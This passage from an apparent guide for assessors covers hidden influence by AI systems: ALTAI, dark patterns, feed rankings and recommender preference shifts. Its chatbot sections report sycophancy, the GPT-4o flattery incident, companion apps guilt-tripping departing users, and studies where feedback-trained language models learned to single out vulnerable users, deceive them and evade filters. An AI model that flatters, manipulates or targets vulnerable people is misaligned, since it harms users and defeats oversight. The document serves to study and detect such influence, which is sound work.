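*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether different people reach the same result. The system assessed was a product recommender that a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods had bought from a supplier. After a practice round on the agency and oversight questions, three researchers each filled in the web version separately. Two senior employees of the platform completed a fourth assessment together. The results differed widely. On transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero, the other two researchers' around 3, and the employees' about 4.

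The tool had no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess when they lacked information. The platform's own staff often could not answer either, because they had bought the component and never seen how it was built. Tokas and colleagues could not tell how much of the disagreement came from missing information and how much from vague questions or differing values. Four assessments of one system are enough to show that a single assessor's score means little, but too few to show how large the disagreement usually is.

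*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports a more positive view from partners in SHAPES, a European health technology project, who considered the tool reliable and easy to use. They gave their impressions of it, whereas Tokas and colleagues compared separate assessments of the same system. The web version's advice can also be incomplete. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, an industrial voice assistant scored lower on agency and oversight than on most other requirements, but the tool generated no recommendations for improving it.

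### How serious the criticisms are

One criticism of the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI is that teams report whether measures exist, not whether they work. This is largely true of the agency questions. A company that made its staff watch one video on manipulation could say that it had taken measures. It is less true of the whole list, since the transparency section asks whether the company continuously surveys users to check that they understand the system's decisions. The list explicitly allows organisations to add questions, so an assessor could follow each agency question about measures with "How do you know they work?"

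The list also has no pass mark. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the complaint that the experts provided no criterion for assessment. Radclyffe and colleagues add that the web version does not show how much each answer counts and makes no allowance for how risky the system is, so software that allocates aeroplane seats faces the same standard as software that flies the plane. The experts have not defined manipulation, so a universal threshold for it would be hard to set, but a company can set its own before it sees any results. For example, the loan assistant's owner could decide to withdraw the timing model if it raises acceptances by more than 1 user in 100 compared with random timing (an invented figure).

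The third complaint is that developers assess their own systems. Radclyffe and colleagues accept that self-assessment is cheap and simple, but say it departs from the normal rules of auditing. In the Norwegian study, however, the platform's employees gave it high scores only on privacy and transparency. Their scores on the other five requirements were about 1 to 1.5, below most of those from one of the outside researchers. But nothing depended on their answers, whereas a company that expects to show its results to customers or a court has more reason to score itself generously. Radclyffe and colleagues even present it as an advantage that a company with a high score could say, after a failure, that it had done everything one could reasonably expect.

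The High-Level Expert Group on AI can answer much of this by pointing to the list's stated purpose, which is to encourage "thoughtful reflection to provoke appropriate action". The group also says that the list does not guarantee compliance. Tokas and colleagues support this defence. They found the scores too inconsistent to use as a measurement, but the process helped them understand the requirements and uncover concerns. However, the platform called the exercise "very little useful" for evaluating its recommender, partly because many questions seemed aimed at companies that build their own AI.

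The defence is partly right, because a list that prompts discussion can help a team that wants to find problems, but it does little about a team that does not. The web version makes this worse by turning the answers into a chart of scores, which looks like a measurement. Buyers and regulators should ask for the evidence behind the answers and give the chart little weight.

### The ethics-by-design guidance for research projects

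The European Commission also has guidance for researchers applying for money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) is that guidance, and it builds on the 2019 Guidelines. It is optional, but much of its language is stricter than the Assessment List's. The list includes a question about measures to mitigate manipulation, while Dainow and Brey write that people "MUST NOT" be deceived or manipulated in any way, and that developers must not purposely stimulate attachment or addiction.

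They also specify what to do in each of six development phases: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, collecting data, detailed design, and testing. In the first phase, the team checks the system's purpose against the ethical requirements, with outside stakeholders if possible, and abandons the project if the two are fundamentally incompatible. Later, the team assigns people to each ethical task and builds in records that an auditor can check.

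The guidance is most concrete about the testing phase, when developers should check whether the people affected understand the system's purpose, its limits and who benefits from it. The version of the loan assistant with an undisclosed commission would probably fail on the last point. Dainow and Brey want developers to treat such a failure as seriously as a software bug and keep working until the system passes. They also warn that some people will mistake a labelled chatbot for a human because they do not know what "chatbot" means.

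Dainow and Brey hold organisations responsible for the ethics of any AI they use, including systems built by others. They advise buyers to ask sellers how they oversee development and to request samples of their documentation. If the Norwegian platform had done this before buying its recommender, its staff might have been able to answer more of the questions.

Even so, the guidance contains no test for manipulation and sets no limit on acceptable influence. A team fills in its yes/no checklist at the objectives phase, before the stress-timed offer exists. Dainow and Brey do call for updated risk assessments during development and for monitoring after release, but those later checks will catch the timing only if someone thinks to compare it with another schedule.

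## Finding hidden influence in interfaces, rankings and feeds

A team that has completed the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI still has to decide where in its product to look for hidden influence. Outside of conversation, the three main places are stimuli too faint or brief to notice, the design of the choices on the screen, and the selection and order of what users see. The evidence is weakest for faint stimuli, although they are the source of the AI Act's word "subliminal".

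### Stimuli below awareness

In a priming experiment, researchers show people a word or picture, called the prime, and measure whether it changes what they do next. To keep people from consciously seeing the prime, they flash it between two strings of random letters. In a classic example described in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025), people had to say whether a visible number was above or below five. They answered faster when a hidden number just before it was on the same side of five. Researchers also have to check that nobody saw the prime, because a few glimpses could produce the effect.

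The idea that hidden messages sell products goes back to a fraud in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed that messages flashed on a cinema screen had raised sales of Coca-Cola by 18.1% and of popcorn by 57.1%. Vicary could never reproduce these results and admitted in 1962 that the experiment was a gimmick to attract clients, but *Subliminal Priming*, a review article, still cites the figures.

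*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) pooled 23 results from nine articles on what people chose after exposure to a hidden brand name or product image. The average effect was d = 0.0045, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations and anything below 0.2 counts as small. The two most negative results came from the same study, and without them the average rose to 0.12, or a correlation of about 0.06. Trappey compares this to raising a success rate from 47% to 53%.

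Even that small effect depends on leaving out the two results that contradict it most. The sample is also probably smaller than the total of 3,565 participants. That total is a sum over all 23 results, and one study supplies ten of those results, each with 106 people, so many people seem to be counted more than once.

Some later experiments did find an effect. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, showed people either the hidden words "Red Bull" or the same letters scrambled. The brand name slightly increased preference for the drink on average. The effect was twice as strong in people who seek out thrills and absent in those who avoid them.

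*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a much more favourable figure. It pooled 351 studies and found a moderate effect on behaviour (d = 0.37), which held up under several corrections for missing null results. But it combined hidden primes with visible ones, such as words in a puzzle, so the figure does not show the effect of hidden primes alone. The paper also lists an earlier analysis of experiments that reminded people of money. That analysis found an effect in published and unpublished studies, but not in those whose researchers had registered their plans in advance.

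The most famous priming result has not held up well either. In 1996 Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after a word puzzle containing words about old age. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) points out that a larger study with automatic timing failed to reproduce this. The words were in plain view and only their supposed effect went unnoticed, so the failure also weakens the case for some influences that are subliminal only in the broad sense.

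Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, tested whether a hidden word can still affect a decision as the decision gets more complicated. Their 40 participants read a sentence such as "Edward is clever" or "Edward is stupid", with the last word hidden, and said whether a friend should hire Edward. They gave the answer that fitted the hidden word 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they had to combine the hidden word with something they had read, for example that the friend wanted a physicist, the figure fell to 54%. When they also had to draw an inference, for example that a physicist has a science degree, they did not reliably beat chance. The researchers made the task easy by showing the question in advance and asking it immediately after the hidden word. Taking out a loan involves comparing costs and alternatives, which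 is closer to the hardest condition.

Yaron and colleagues tested whether hidden stimuli push different people in opposite directions, so that the effects cancel out in the average. They reanalysed 26 null results from eight studies, using tests that could detect such effects, and found none. Because they selected only null results, they cannot show that positive findings elsewhere are wrong. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* that unconscious priming does occur. Researchers therefore disagree about whether these effects exist even in the laboratory. Bermúdez and colleagues add that the effects rarely last beyond a tenth of a second and seem to trigger only actions that people already intend.

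There is therefore very little evidence that anyone can change an important decision with a stimulus below awareness. The European Commission's example, an inaudible sound that keeps a truck driver at the wheel for too long, was hypothetical. An assessor should still check for such stimuli, because it takes little time. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second shows each frame for about 17 milliseconds, and an assessor can find an image that brief by stepping through the video frame by frame. They can also check the audio for sounds outside the range of hearing. If they find nothing, they should spend the remaining time on influence in plain view, which Replication Index also describes as the more plausible threat from AI.

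### Choice design

Dark patterns influence users through features they can see. A default, such as a pre-ticked box, sets the outcome for everyone who does nothing. False urgency, such as a countdown that restarts when the page reloads, makes waiting seem risky. Obstruction puts extra steps in front of the option the company does not want people to choose. Because users never see a neutral version of the page, on which they might have refused, they can easily mistake the result for their own free choice.

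Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how much such designs matter. At the end of a survey on privacy, they offered almost 2,000 Americans a fictitious plan for data protection and identity theft, and assigned each person at random to one of three designs. The neutral one let people accept or decline. The mild one recommended accepting and sent people who wanted to decline through further screens. The aggressive one added more screens with a countdown and a confusingly worded last question. Strahilevitz (2022) presented these results to California's privacy regulator:

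| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

These are large effects. Out of every 100 people, the mild design gained about 14 customers who would otherwise have refused, and the aggressive one about 26, even on the stricter count. The gap between the two columns implies that roughly one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version before the end. A company that looks only at people who finish will therefore overestimate how well its design works and miss a sign that it is driving people away.

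The aggressive design also annoyed people, but the mild one caused no such backlash. The mild design is more worrying as a hidden influence because it more than doubled acceptance while giving people little reason to complain. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to it.

People in a survey may click carelessly. Nobody had to pay, so the experiment cannot show how many would have cancelled before the first bill. It also combined several tactics, so the rates do not show the effect of a countdown alone. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective.

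In a preliminary draft, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) report a similar result on real websites. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the cookie banners they saw. Hiding the options behind an additional click increased consent the most, while changes to the visual design alone had smaller effects. But even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence of manipulation unless the assessor knows the rate under a neutral design.

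An assessor can inspect choice design by going through the product as a new user and counting the steps needed to accept and to refuse. Reloading the page or changing the device's clock will expose many false countdowns. The company's records of past design tests are even more useful, because they often contain the neutral version and its acceptance rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that users of the loan assistant can accept a loan with one tap but have to pass three screens to decline it. The assessor should ask for a trial in which either answer takes one tap, and count people who close the app as well as those who decline. The assessor could also ask users how free they felt to refuse, a question Strahilevitz lists.

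### Search rankings and social media feeds

A ranking system sets the order of items, and a feed also selects which ones appear. Even when every item is accurate, the order and selection can influence people, because they pay most attention to the top and never see what the system left out. People may know the system's purpose and still miss how it influences them. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the example of people who know that a feed is designed to keep them on the platform but do not notice that it does so by occasionally recommending posts sympathetic to a conspiracy theory.

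In 2015, Epstein and Robertson published the best-known experiments on search rankings. Across five experiments, more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India used a mock search engine to read about candidates. Everyone had access to the same pages, but the order favoured one candidate, the other or neither. According to Bermúdez and colleagues, the biased rankings changed voting preferences by more than 20%, and many participants were unaware of the bias. In some versions, Epstein and Robertson placed one page favouring the opponent near the top, which made people less likely to notice the bias.

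The figure of 20% describes growth in the favoured candidate's support. In a group of 100 people, a rise from 50 supporters to 60 would count as 20%, although only 10 people have changed sides. Many of the Americans were choosing between Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about, whereas a voter in a real campaign has other sources and usually some prior opinion. The experiments show that order can matter a great deal when people have little other information, which may be common when they search for a loan or a medical treatment.

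Facebook's experiment on emotions was far larger but found a much smaller effect. For one week in January 2012, researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users, and in 2014 they reported the effect on what those users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The changes were around a tenth of a percentage point or less, and the largest effect was d = 0.02. Critics objected that the users had not knowingly agreed to take part. They also doubted that counting words measures mood, since someone may write less cheerfully out of tact when friends are unhappy.

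In a study published in 2023, Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation.

In an experiment published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them up for some people and down for others. People who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. Ten days is too short to show whether such a change lasts, and people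 who install research software may not be typical users.

Gauthier and colleagues (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one over seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards more conservative positions on some political questions. Users who switched away from it did not move back. One explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then continued to appear in the chronological feed. This may also help explain why Guess and colleagues found so little, since turning off an algorithm does not undo the changes it has already caused.

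Most of the measured changes are small, and they depend on what the feed promotes and what it replaces. These results therefore don't support the idea that a feed can make people believe anything. A small average effect can still matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, and the effect on a few of them can be much larger.

An assessor should therefore ask for the exact quantity that the ranking system maximises, a sample of what it showed and left out, and a comparison group that received a different order. The period the comparison covers also matters, because people may keep the accounts they followed or the habits they formed under the old order. If the budgeting app ranks ways to cover a shortfall and puts its own loan first and a later rent payment last, the assessor can ask the provider to shuffle the list for some users, then check how many of them still borrow.

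### How a system learns to change its users

Like the loan assistant's timing, influence through a feed can arise without anyone planning it, if the makers of a recommender system reward total engagement over time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe the problem in a way that allows a short derivation. In simplified form, the system looks for the rule $\pi$ for choosing content that makes this sum as large as possible:

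$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(u_t,x_t)\right]$$

Here $u_t$ stands for the user's preferences at time $t$, $x_t$ for the item the user picks from what the system shows, and $r$ for the resulting engagement, for example in minutes. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that could happen. Because the user's next preferences, $u_{t+1}$, depend partly on what the system shows now, the system can increase the sum either by finding items that suit the user's present preferences or by changing those preferences so that later items produce more engagement.

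Suppose that the budgeting app has a feed with two kinds of posts, saving tips and alarming stories about money. At first, a user spends 6 minutes on tips or 4 on alarming stories. Tips leave the user's preferences as they are. A session of alarming stories makes the user anxious, and from then on such stories hold the user for 10 minutes and tips for only 3. All these numbers are invented. Over two sessions, the system has four options:

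| First session | Second session | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tips (6) | Tips (6) | 12 |
| Tips (6) | Alarming stories (4) | 10 |
| Alarming stories (4) | Tips (3) | 7 |
| Alarming stories (4) | Alarming stories (10) | 14 |

A system that maximises each session separately shows tips from the start and keeps showing them, for a total of 12 minutes. One that maximises the total gets 2 fewer minutes in the first session but 4 more in the second. It needs no concept of anxiety to do this, because training only has to try different sequences on many users and keep those with the highest totals.

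The effect need not be reliable either. Suppose that alarming stories change only a fraction $p$ of users, and that the system returns to tips for everyone else. Over $T$ sessions, trying to change a user loses 2 minutes once and gains an average of $4p$ minutes in each of the remaining $T-1$ sessions, so it increases total time whenever $p > 1/(2(T-1))$. It has to work on more than half of users if there are two sessions, but only on more than one in twenty if there are eleven. Companies may adopt a longer horizon to look beyond the next click, but doing so also rewards the system for weaker influence.

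The incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since real users may leave the app when it makes them miserable. Rewarding only the next click reduces the incentive but doesn't remove the influence, because a system can change people's preferences even if it isn't designed to gain from doing so. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a short-term recommender pushed users in the same direction as a long-term one, though less strongly. Training chatbots on user feedback can create a similar incentive.

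### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies predict how a recommender will change its users before they release it. A neural network learns to estimate each user's preferences from records of what earlier systems showed people and what they chose, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To test a new recommender, the company has it show items to simulated users. The network predicts a choice, adds it to the user's history, updates the preferences and repeats these steps to forecast what users will come to want.

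The forecast then needs something to be compared with. The researchers call this baseline "safe shifts" and try two versions. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences that the user would develop with a feed that selects items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. For either baseline, they calculate the distance

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r(u_t,x_t)-r(u_t^{\text{safe}},x_t)\right]$$

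The distance measures how much less the items that users choose under the new recommender would have appealed to the same users if their preferences had followed the baseline. A large distance is a reason to investigate. The company can also build the comparison into training by rewarding the system for items that appeal to users' current, initial and natural preferences at once.

They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The table gives average scores for three of the recommenders, and higher is better in every column.

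| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender had the highest engagement of the three, so a company that tracked only engagement would have picked it. But its users ended up choosing things that would have been worth nothing to them by their original preferences. The penalty fixed most of this problem. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and few companies would give that up voluntarily.

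In practice, nobody can observe users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with the network's estimates. These still ranked the penalised system higher, but they overstated the unpenalised system's combined score, giving 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. An assessor who uses such a model should trust its ranking of two systems more than its estimate of how much either one changes people.

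The experiment is also little evidence of how often real feeds shift preferences. The researchers deliberately built a world in which users became more predictable, and so more profitable, when they held certain preferences. Real people's preferences also depend on their friends, their work and what they believe about the world, and a model might need far more data to capture those influences.

A harder problem is that someone has to decide which changes in preference are legitimate, since mathematics alone can't determine this. If the initial preferences are the standard, every change counts against the system, including a user's growing interest in saving. Using a random feed as the standard allows for some change, but the feed is only as neutral as the collection it draws from. If most posts in the budgeting app advertise credit, a random selection will also push users towards borrowing,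 and the method will count this as natural change. Someone also has to choose the weights in the penalty. Carroll and colleagues weighted all three scores equally, but a company under pressure to grow could quietly choose other weights.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that their method will flag some harmless systems. They intend it as a cautious first check, and it works reasonably well as one if a person investigates each warning. That person would need more than the estimated preferences. A user who distrusted loans in January and readily accepts one in June may have learned how credit works or given in after months of offers, and the estimates could be identical in both cases.

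## Finding hidden influence in chatbots and writing assistants

A chatbot's users can read every word it writes to them, so an assessor has no faint stimulus to search for and often no page layout to inspect. But users may still not know why the chatbot gave a particular answer, what it left out, or how a long series of answers has changed them.

Natural conversation and personalisation make an AI assistant more helpful, but they also leave people open to inappropriate influence (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024). *Manipulation and the AI Act* adds that this influence can build up gradually. A chatbot could deepen someone's low mood over weeks or months through conversations that would each seem insignificant to an assessor. Assessors therefore need conversations from many users, and from the same users over time.

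### Suggestions that finish the user's sentence

Writing assistants influence people without addressing them. The first large experiment on this used GPT-3, a model several generations old, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either for or against social media.

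People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone. Their opinions also shifted, though less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with an assistant that favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect on attitudes was small in either direction, at about d = 0.2. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already shared the assistant's view, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

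Jakesch and colleagues did not ask people's opinions before the task because they feared this would commit people to a position. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, did ask beforehand in the second of two experiments published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help, some received suggestions in favour of testing, and some read the AI's arguments as a list before they began.

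People who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. A shift of that size would result if almost half of them moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a weak yes. The list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the result. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. They had chosen to refuse it, so they were not a random group, but the finding suggests that an assessor should not measure influence by counting accepted suggestions.

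For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, felons' right to vote, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while those without one did not. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others immediately afterwards. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes the co-author Mor Naaman as saying "Nothing helped". Across the experiments, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

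Even a user who knows from a warning that the assistant is biased may not notice what the bias has changed, so the influence remains hidden in one of the three senses. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning might work better next to each suggestion, but the team has not tested this, or whether the shift lasts for weeks. The researchers built the bias in deliberately, so their results show how a biased assistant can affect its users, but not how biased the assistants in ordinary email programs are.

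Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers* of why people miss the influence. They had 19 people write with a biased assistant, then discussed a replay of the session with each of them. Writers normally pause to think of what to say next, but here a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and the participants began to judge it instead. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion but spent the next sentences arguing against it, so the assistant still chose their subject.

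These writers felt in control because they could refuse or edit any sentence the assistant suggested, but they had no say over which ideas it showed them. The team also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that the topics of the essays followed those of the suggestions. The median user of an assistant took a quarter of their text from it and finished only about 10% sooner, presumably because reading and judging the suggestions took up much of the time saved.

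Suppose the budgeting app helps users write notes about their plans. Someone types "To cover the rent this month I could" and the app suggests "take out a small loan". The user can delete this, but "ask my landlord for another week" would have completed the sentence just as well. An assessor can enter a few hundred such openings, count how often each solution comes up, and compare the results with the options an independent debt adviser would list.

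### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is even harder to notice than a slanted suggestion, because it reinforces the user's own opinion. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people who answered similar requests for advice. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided in every case that the poster had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

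The first figure leaves out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. These made up more than two-thirds of the typical model's answers to general requests for advice. The researchers report the same pattern when they count these replies in various ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not describe the chatbots people use now.

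The three experiments on people matter more for an assessor. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how far the answers of participants who received approval differed from those of participants who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

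| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic setting, where people knew the other person and had presumably thought about the conflict before. A one-point shift on a seven-point scale is still large for one short conversation. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

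For the live chats, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This weakens the comparison, because some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite than they would have been without any chatbot. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took these as approval, so not taking sides may not be enough for a chatbot to avoid sycophancy.

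People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much as one they believed a human had written. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgement either. Many users saw that the approving chatbot agreed with them but mistook this for an independent opinion, describing the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". The effect was stronger in people who considered their adviser objective. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which someone in the middle of a quarrel would find hard to notice.

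A simple check is to ask the same question from both sides. An assessor could give the loan assistant identical account data and write "I'm thinking of borrowing €500, is that sensible?" in one conversation and "I'd rather not borrow €500, is that sensible?" in another. If the assistant answers yes to both, its answer depends on what the user wants to hear.

### How training on approval produces flattery

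Participants in these experiments rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Companies often collect such ratings and train models on them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If part of the score comes from users' approval and users approve of flattery, training will produce more flattery, even though nobody asked for it.

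How much more depends on the weight of the other signals. Suppose that a company scores each answer as

$$R=(1-w)\,Q+w\,A$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the advice as judged by experts, $A$ is the user's approval and $w$ is the weight of approval. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9 (invented figures). With $w=0.2$, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With $w=0.5$, the flattering one wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The change happens at $w=1/3$, so a company can raise the weight of approval several times without any visible harm and then tip the model into flattery with one more small step.

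On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

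OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the company's early assessment of its own product, and it did not publish the weights or a test of each change.

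The account also explains why nobody stopped the release. The company's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users' response was positive. Flattery can itself make users satisfied, so a satisfaction survey cannot show that a system is free of it. The assessor should ask what the reward consisted of, when the company last changed the weights, and whether any tester objected.

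### Learning which users to mislead

People noticed the GPT-4o update within days partly because it affected users in general. A system that misled only a few users could escape notice for much longer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style chats and travel bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive these users for better ratings. In one conversation, a model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week.

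In another version, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics. The models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A short calculation shows why so small a share is enough. Suppose that a manipulative reply gains 5 points of approval from a vulnerable user and loses 1 point with anyone else (invented figures), and that a fraction $q$ of users are vulnerable. A model that treats everyone alike gains from manipulation only if

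$$5q>1-q,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad q>\tfrac{1}{6}$$

At 2%, a model that used the tactic on everyone would lose. But a model that can tell the two groups apart uses the tactic only where it works, so it gains whenever $q$ is above zero. If $q$ is small, the model only needs more conversations to learn the pattern, and a popular chatbot has millions.

This also affects how an assessor should sample conversations. If 2% of them contain manipulation, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none ($0.98^{50}\approx0.36$). A sample of about 150 reduces that chance to 5%, but the assessor still has to recognise the three or so bad conversations among the rest. Looking first at the users who have most to lose is better. For the loan assistant, these could be people with repeated overdrafts or people who write late at night. The assessor would compare their conversations with those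 of users in no difficulty.

The team also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in ordinary safety training and by using another language model to filter out bad replies. Both methods helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes produced subtler manipulation. A provider's report that a filter found nothing is therefore weak evidence unless someone has also tested whether the filter catches subtle manipulation.

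The simulation shows that training on approval can be enough to make models look for vulnerable people, even when nobody tells them to. It cannot show how many real users would reward such treatment, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react and how many of them would be vulnerable. Real people might be harder to read, or might complain, and commercial training combines approval with many other signals. OpenAI's experience shows that an approval signal can distort a real product, but not that ChatGPT singled out particular users. It is therefore reasonable to require any provider that trains on user feedback to look for targeting, although the evidence does not show that every such provider has the problem.

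### What companion apps say when users leave

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users often say goodbye before leaving, which is unusual for an app. Across three chatbots, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and still has time to respond.

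The researchers then tested six popular apps with 1,200 farewells. After four exchanges, the user said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. 37% of the replies contained one of six kinds of emotional pressure, including guilt ("You're leaving already?"), fear of missing out, and role-played physical restraint. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of them, so companion apps evidently don't have to respond this way.

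De Freitas and colleagues describe these as real farewells, but GPT-4o played the user. The replies came from the actual apps, so the audit is good evidence of what the apps write to new users. It is weaker evidence of what they write to someone who has used them for two years, who may receive more pressure or less. The audit also can't establish whether the companies planned these replies. Training on engagement could have produced them, and so could romantic fiction in the models' training data.

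To find out whether the pressure works, the researchers ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion and then received either a manipulative or an ordinary reply to their goodbye. The most effective tactics increased activity after the goodbye, such as writing further messages, up to 14 times. People normally do almost nothing after saying goodbye, so the absolute increase was smaller than that multiple suggests. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The same tactics made them more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would abandon the app and to speak badly of it. These effects were strongest when the language was clingy or coercive.

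Pressure of this kind is only partly hidden. "Please don't leave" is an open plea, and many participants recognised it as manipulation. "Before you go, I want to tell you one more thing" is harder to recognise, because people often say such things innocently, and a single user cannot know that the app responds like this whenever anyone tries to leave. A company that measures only time spent would count the extra minutes as success and not learn that customers were angry until they cancelled.

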